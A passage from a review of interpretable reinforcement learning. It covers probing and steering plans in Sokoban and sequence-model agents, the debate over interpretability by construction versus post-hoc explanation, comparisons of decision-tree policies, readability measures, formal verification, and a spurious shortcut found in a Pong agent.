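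The reward includes a small penalty for every step, and the network usually takes short routes. However, one experiment showed that it does not measure length, which would be hard to guess from ordinary play. When the researchers set up its memory with two unfinished routes, 13 and 7 squares long and each two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer one. It normally picks the shorter route only because the two halves meet sooner. Demin and Ponomaryov's agent also ignores length when all the steps in its plans are certain, but a reader can see this from the definition of fitness, whereas finding it in the network took a detailed study of the weights.

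### Better interventions and remaining gaps

Taufeeque and colleagues also compared direct changes to the channels with changes based on probes. The table shows how often each could make the agent take a different action, measured on 10,000 moves.

| What the researchers changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next action over the whole grid | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next action at the agent's square | 98.9% |
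| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Activations, using a box probe | 82.5% |
| Activations, using an agent probe | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the weaker probe results to probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The agent path channels affect the action only when the agent is not pushing a box, so they had a lower rate than the box channels. The 20.7% for agent probes is compatible with the rates above 90% that Bush and colleagues found, because the experiments differed. Bush and colleagues used a different network and kept changing the plan throughout levels designed to offer two routes, while Taufeeque and colleagues tested single moves in ordinary levels.

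The account of the network does not yet explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, which it sometimes does to save walking. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also change which plan the network selects, for no apparent reason.

"Get this box to that target" is a natural subgoal in Sokoban, and the decoded routes show which box goes to which target. But they do not show the order in which the agent will move the boxes, apart from a rough division into earlier and later moves. That gap matters to anyone looking for a subgoal hierarchy, because a reward machine consists almost entirely of the order of subgoals.

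### Subgoals in a sequence model

The Sokoban studies recovered plans for one puzzle. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) extracted reusable skills from a network's activations and used them to learn new tasks. They began with sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do. They trained these models on recordings of expert agents visiting coloured cells in a particular order. In one environment the agent moved around a 7 by 7 grid, and in the other it controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings contained no rewards or subgoals.

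The grid had four subgoals, each a pair of colours to visit in order. Linear probes could partly identify the current one from the model's activations. Their accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% in the middle layers, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four equally common subgoals. The probes assigned a higher probability to the correct subgoal as the agent's moves gave more evidence of where it was heading.

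To test whether the activations could also direct behaviour, the researchers trained a small controller for each subgoal. It changes the activations e in one layer by a fixed rule:

e ← e + Ue

Here U is a table of learned numbers, with a separate table for each subgoal. Switching the controllers on in the right order made the model complete longer tasks, with subgoals in orders it had not seen in training. This worked best in the middle of the model, although researchers could still read the subgoal with probes near the end. As in the nine-layer Sokoban network, the places where researchers could read a subgoal only partly matched the places where they could best change it.

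These controllers needed subgoal labels. The next step was a second network, the metacontroller, that learned to produce controllers without any. During training it sees a whole recording, and it has to help the original model predict each action. It describes each controller by a short code, z, which it updates at every step:

new z = β × proposed z + (1 − β) × old z

The old controller stays active when β is near 0, and a new one takes over when β is near 1. β stayed near these extremes even though the training didn't explicitly require it to, and it jumped to 1 almost exactly when the expert moved on to its next subgoal. In Sutton and colleagues' terms for skills, the controlled model supplies the sub-policy and β supplies the stop condition.

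The original model had to stay fixed for this to work. When the researchers trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start.

Reinforcement learning can then choose among codes instead of single moves. The test task in the grid had six subgoals in a row, twice as many as in the recordings, and gave a reward only at the end. The sequence model had about a one in a million chance of completing it by random sampling. If each code reliably led to one of the four subgoals, choosing codes at random would succeed about once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts. Reinforcement learning over codes reached a high success rate in both environments, while ordinary fine-tuning and an earlier hierarchical method, CompILE, did not succeed within a million episodes.

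The codes are less convincing as readable subgoals. To label a code, the researchers watched which colour the robot reached while it was active. They then switched the code on partway through runs in new layouts. A "go to blue" code should send the robot to blue from wherever it is. Switching on these codes raised the rate of reaching the intended colour from 23% to 36%. For a move between two colours that never followed each other in training, the rate rose from 10% to 24%. The robot still missed the intended colour most of the time. The agent that Lyu and colleagues built for Montezuma's Revenge would have heavily penalised a skill with that success rate. Kobayashi and colleagues also caution that their environments were simple and controlled, and that larger models and tasks remain to be studied.

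### What a person has to supply

A probe can find only what researchers think to look for. Bush and colleagues correctly guessed that a Sokoban agent stores how it will approach each square, but they found little sign of this in an agent that plays a simplified version of Pac-Man. Limiting the prediction to the next 16 steps worked better, though they suspect that even this only correlates with what the agent plans. A failed probe is also weak evidence that a plan is absent, because the network may store the plan across many squares or in a form that a linear probe can't read. Demin and Ponomaryov's agent, by contrast, finds and defines its own subgoals. The metacontroller comes closer to this than a probe does, since it finds the boundaries between subgoals without labels, but people still have to work out what its codes mean.

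Researchers also have to study each new network separately. Bush and colleagues trained new probes for every version they examined, and in two of them the interventions worked only after they multiplied the probe weights by four. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the same mechanisms in four more separately trained networks of the same design, and found path channels and the weights that extend paths in all four, and the competition between directions in most. This suggests the general account carries over, but the individual channels did not have the same roles. An automatic labelling method helped, although its labels for path channels matched the hand-made ones only moderately well, with an F1 score of 0.74.

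Correcting a network is harder than correcting a list of rules. Klissarov and colleagues compare skills to functions in a computer program, which a programmer can repair one at a time. Taufeeque and colleagues made a similar repair to a network that failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 because long paths faded before they were complete. Multiplying the weights that maintain its memory by 1.2 let it solve levels up to 25 by 25. But larger increases could trap the plan in a loop and make other activations change chaotically, because the same weights support many parts of the computation.

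In return, researchers don't have to restrict how the network learns or what it can represent. Demin and Ponomaryov's method assumes that achieving one subgoal never makes another impossible. This assumption often fails in Sokoban, where pushing a box onto the wrong target can leave another box unable to reach a free one. The DRC network learned from rewards alone to avoid such mistakes, and the researchers could study its plans after training.

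## Interpretability by construction and explanation after training compared

Explaining a trained network takes a lot of work and usually leaves gaps. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that when a decision matters, people should use a readable model from the start. Rudin writes about predictions in fields such as medicine and criminal justice, but most of the argument also applies to agents that act step by step.

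### Why an explanation must sometimes be wrong

If a simple model fitted to explain a complicated one always agreed with it, the simple model could replace it. If the complicated model is still needed, the two must therefore disagree in some cases. When the explanation matches the complicated model in 90% of cases, a person relying on it can't tell whether the case at hand is among the other 10%.

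A surrogate policy's errors compound over a sequence of actions. If the surrogate agrees with the original network on 90% of decisions, and the disagreements are independent, it predicts a 20-step route correctly only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

An explanation can closely match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But age and criminal record are correlated with race, so a model could match the scores by using race even if COMPAS used only age and criminal record.

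The argument applies to models that stand in for the whole of another model. It does not apply to STACHE's reports on single decisions, which are exact but each cover only a small part of the policy. It also stops applying once an extracted tree controls the agent, because the agent is then interpretable by construction. The dispute is about whether to leave an opaque network in control and trust a separate account of it.

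Rudin also rejects the common belief that readable models must perform worse. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data, which significantly improved the predictions.

### Two replies to Rudin

A model in a readable form, such as a decision tree, can still be too large to understand. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer give the example of a robot crossing a 5 by 5 by 5 grid, where a tree that exactly reproduces an optimal policy has 68 tests. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) cites Zachary Lipton's point that a deep tree can be harder to read than a compact neural network. Emunds and colleagues moved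 their rules from single actions to skills because rules for single actions become too complex.

This reply is weaker when a tree is large because it copies one particular policy. For the same robot, Vos and Verwer found a tree with seven tests that performs as well as the one with 68.

Readable rules also need readable inputs. The rule "if oxygen is low, surface" explains little if an opaque network reads the oxygen gauge and sometimes gets it wrong. Emunds and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the list of objects directly from the game software, and Kohler and colleagues also used Atari games that supply such lists. An agent with a camera would most likely need a neural network to produce the list, and its decisions would be readable only after that step. Rudin's claim about performance is likewise strongest for data that already consist of meaningful features. Demin and Ponomaryov's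 agent meets this condition because its sensors report item types directly.

### Performance on the same tasks

Vos and Verwer compared two ways of building a small tree. VIPER imitates a teacher, while their own method, OMDT, searches directly for the tree with the highest return. It treats the search as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of equations and inequalities in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. One group of unknowns, x(s, a), records how often the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. A solver then maximises

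expected return = Σ x(s, a) × r(s, a)

where r(s, a) is the average reward for that action. Some constraints keep the frequencies consistent with the environment's transition probabilities. Others force x(s, a) to be zero unless a tree of the permitted size would choose a in s. The solver also calculates an upper limit on the return of any such tree. When its best tree reaches the limit, it has proved that no tree of that size does better.

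Both methods built trees three levels deep, with at most seven tests, for 13 small environments. VIPER's teacher was an exactly optimal policy, not a neural network, so a poor teacher can't explain VIPER's failures. After up to two hours, OMDT had the higher average score in eight environments and VIPER in two, and they tied in three. The table gives six of the results, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy of any size scores 1.

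| Environment | States | VIPER | OMDT | Time to prove OMDT's tree optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 4 by 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 2 seconds |
| FrozenLake, 12 by 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | Over 2 hours |
| Traffic lights | 361 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 20 minutes |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 7 minutes |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 | Over 2 hours |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | Over 2 hours |

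The larger FrozenLake grid shows how imitation goes wrong. The teacher often crosses the right side of the grid, so VIPER used part of its tree to copy the teacher's moves there. But the tree was too small to copy the whole policy, so it had too little capacity left to keep the agent out of the holes on the left, and the agent never reached the right side.

OMDT's trees performed nearly as well as the best policy of any size in eight of the 13 environments, so using a small tree often sacrifices little performance in a small environment. In Tic-Tac-Toe, the largest environment, OMDT did not match VIPER within two hours. OMDT also needs every transition probability in advance, whereas VIPER can work from a simulator.

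*Iterative Bounding MDPs* removes that requirement by having an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm build the tree. Its method, CUSTARD, gives the agent extra actions that test its state, such as whether its position is above 25. Each test carries a small penalty, and the agent must choose its real action from the test results alone, so its policy is equivalent to a decision tree. A neural network can learn the policy, and the finished tree reproduces the network's decisions exactly.

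The researchers compared CUSTARD with VIPER in PrereqWorld, where an agent makes items that require other items. This task resembles the item-picking task, except that the agent can see which items it already has. With seven items, both methods earned almost exactly the best possible reward, but CUSTARD's trees were about four levels deep and VIPER's about six. The difference in size grew with the number of items.

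They also tested a three-lane road with one safe but slightly less rewarding lane and two lanes with potholes. When they limited tree depth, CUSTARD kept to the safe lane if its tree was too small to avoid the potholes. VIPER was still trained to imitate an expert that used the other lanes, and it earned less reward. However, they had designed the road so that pruning a good large tree would not give the best small one, which favours CUSTARD.

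*Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) directly compared readable rules with neural networks. The agent replaces the Q-table with ten weighted rules for each action and estimates an action's value by adding the weights of the rules whose conditions hold. The table shows average rewards over ten runs. PPO is a widely used method for training neural policies.

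| Task | Q-table | Deep Q-network | PPO | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −149.0 | −147.5 | −150.4 | −147.7 |
| Cliff Walking | −13.0 | −13.0 | −101.3 | −13.0 |
| Taxi | 10.6 | 3.3 | −64.1 | −21.5 |
| Blackjack | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.455 | 0.464 |
| Postman, 4 by 4 | 34.8 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 34.3 |
| Postman, 5 by 5 | 35.8 | 33.8 | −58.1 | 32.5 |
| Postman, 7 by 7 | 28.2 | 27.3 | −91.6 | 28.6 |

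Yang and colleagues conclude that the rules match or exceed the neural methods. That is fair for most of the tasks but not for Taxi, where they attribute the rules' weaker performance to the fixed number of rules. A plain Q-table did about as well as the rules or better on every task, so these results are weak evidence about problems that need a neural network. PPO's very low scores on such small tasks may also be due to poor settings.

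All these comparisons test readable and opaque methods on the same tasks, but the agents chose single actions and did not discover subgoals. There is less same-task evidence about subgoal hierarchies. The hybrids for Montezuma's Revenge and Seaquest did well against neural agents, but people or a language model had given them information that those agents lacked. Schema scored 14 points lower on hard puzzle games when prose notes replaced its program, though a language model controlled it in both cases. Demin and Ponomaryov's experiments provide no same-task evidence, and their agent's scores can't be compared with those of the Sokoban network because the two agents never attempted the same task.

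### Measuring readability without readers

Simulatability can mean how easily a person can work out a single action or how easily a person can read the whole policy, a distinction Kohler and colleagues take from Lipton. A balanced decision tree with 1,023 tests uses only ten of them to choose an action, but a reader has to study all 1,023 to know the policy. By contrast, Kohler and colleagues show a policy for Mountain Car that consists of three short formulas, which are quick to read but require six multiplications with awkward decimals for every decision.

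Kohler and colleagues estimate the effort of following one decision by how long a computer takes to choose an action, and the effort of reading the whole policy by its size in bytes. They first "unfold" each policy into plain Python that performs one operation at a time. Without this step, much of the work is hidden in library code, and small and large policies of the same kind get almost the same score.

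One study produced about 40,000 policies by training simpler models to imitate neural networks. In standard control tasks, trees were more readable than networks when readability was measured by decision time. When it was measured by size, some networks were more readable than trees with a similar number of parameters.

No type of policy was best in every environment. A small network gave the best balance of reward and readability in LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, and a tree gave the best balance in Pong. Only fairly simple policies solved Pong. None of the imitations solved Seaquest, where each state has 180 numbers, compared with 20 in Pong.

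These measures don't account for meaning. A computer compares "oxygen" with 10 as quickly as it compares "feature 43" with 10, though only "oxygen" means anything to a reader. The measures are also hard to apply to policies with loops, because the unfolded length of such a policy can change from one step to the next. Demin and Ponomaryov's agent would have this problem, since it may go through several levels of subgoals before choosing an action.

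Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, use a simpler measure, the number of leaves in a tree. They train a tree to imitate a network, remove the branches the agent uses least, and test the agent again. They keep a cut only if the reward stays high enough, because a rarely used branch can still be crucial. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, one of the last cuts reduced the tree from eight leaves to six with no loss of reward.

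In a version of LunarLander, pruning reduced the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, and its reward fell from 90% to 78% of the network's. The smaller tree averaged 206 points, just above the 200 that Kohler and colleagues count as solving the task. Reward fluctuated as the tree was pruned. Trees with around 120 leaves earned only 52% to 62% of the network's reward, and removing one more leaf from the 32-leaf tree reduced its share to 64%. Results varied so much between tests that some of these differences may be due to chance.

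Even a short list of rules can mislead, because the agent acts on the rules' totals and a person can't understand its choices by reading one rule at a time. For example, one of Yang and colleagues' blackjack rules subtracts 0.538 from the value of stopping when the dealer shows 9 or more and the player has at most 20. They interpret it as a reason to consider another card even on 20. But the rule covers almost every hand the player can hold, and another rule adds 0.349 for stopping on 20 or more.

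Some papers claim readability without measuring it. In *Deduction with Induction*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues say their method is more interpretable than earlier ones. Their evidence is a list of the rules it extracted, such as one that sends the agent to the key if the agent doesn't have it.

Kohler and colleagues cite user studies in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models based on equations. Those studies used classifiers, which make separate predictions, whereas each decision an agent makes changes the situation it faces next. The performance and readability comparisons above did not test whether people could predict an agent's next action or correct a faulty agent. Their evidence of readability consists of proxies and the researchers' own reading of the rules, and Ringer and Tokic say that user studies are still necessary. A good study would include a group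 that only watched the agent, because people might predict a simple agent just as well without seeing its rules.

### What a computer can prove about a small policy

A program can check a small tree thoroughly if it has an exact model of the environment. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, present a tool called dtPaynt, which finds the best tree of a given depth and is much faster than OMDT. It works as follows:

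1. It calculates the best policy with no limit on size.
2. If this policy is no better than the best small tree so far, it stops searching this group of policies.
3. Otherwise, it checks whether a small tree can express the policy. If one can, that tree becomes the new best.
4. If none can, it splits the group into smaller ones and repeats the process for each.

In one example, a robot has to leave a slippery maze. The best policy takes 12.8 steps on average, but it needs a tree four levels deep. The best tree with two levels takes 13.3 steps. The tool can also shrink existing trees. For a model with 1.5 million states, it reduced a tree from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1% of the performance.

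*dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set a permitted loss in performance, ε, instead of a tree depth. The tool simplifies a tree, then uses a model checker to calculate the tree's performance. It returns the tree only if its performance from the starting state is within ε of the best possible.

In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles. Every move has a 10% chance of sliding the robot south instead. A tree for the complete optimal policy has 33 nodes. Ignoring places the robot never reaches and making similar simplifications reduces it to 21 nodes without any loss. If the chance of success may fall by up to 0.001, five nodes are enough. The robot then goes up to the top edge, right to the far edge, and down.

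With a permitted loss of 0.01, the tool needed only a single-node tree for nearly half the test problems. Such a tree gives the same action for every situation, and the agent chooses at random wherever that action is unavailable. A reader learns mainly that the other choices have little effect on performance.

The guarantee applies only to the chosen starting state, so the five-node tree might fail badly if the robot were placed somewhere it normally never reaches. Reinforcement-learning agents also rarely have an exact model. If Demin and Ponomaryov's rules served as the model, a proof would be only as reliable as the probabilities the agent had estimated by counting.

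Computers can also check neural networks, but some networks take much longer to check than others. For each environment, Kohler and colleagues generated 500 random questions about whether any state in a certain range could make a network choose an action in a certain range. The time needed to prove that no such state existed grew exponentially as the networks became less readable by the researchers' measures. They did not time trees, because checking a tree requires different software and the results would not be comparable. They raise the same objection to Bastani and colleagues' earlier finding that trees are faster to verify, so it remains unclear how much of the difference comes from the policies rather than the software.

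### A hidden shortcut in Pong

Reading a policy can reveal a fault that nobody was looking for, whereas a proof covers only the properties someone chose to check. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found such a fault in Pong while studying agents that base their decisions on concepts people can name, in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In Pong, the player uses a paddle to return the ball past an opponent. Because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball, an agent can learn to watch that paddle instead of the ball. It may then play well in training but fail against an opponent that moves differently.

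The problem resembles the one with COMPAS and race. The ball and the opponent's paddle move together, so a surrogate policy can agree with the network almost perfectly while relying on the wrong one. Bastani and colleagues' Pong trees could not have exposed the shortcut, because they took only the ball and the player's own paddle as inputs. A saliency map might highlight the ball and both paddles without showing which of them determines the agent's move.

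A post-hoc experiment could show whether a Pong agent relies on the opponent's paddle by holding the paddle still while the ball moves, much as Atrey and colleagues moved objects in other games. But someone would first have to suspect that the agent relies on it. A readable policy would list the opponent's paddle among the conditions for moving up or down. Delfosse and colleagues present the shortcut as a new discovery, although researchers had been extracting explanations from Pong agents since at least 2018. This suggests that the earlier explanations had not revealed it, but a test in which different people examine the same agent with different methods would provide stronger evidence.

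Someone reading the policy would still have to recognise the condition as a fault. Copying the opponent works as long as the opponent follows the ball, and nothing in the rule indicates that this might change. Someone who notices the problem can remove the opponent's paddle from the agent's vocabulary and retrain the agent. A network that learns from images has no such vocabulary, so its designers would have to hide the paddle or vary the opponent's behaviour during training.
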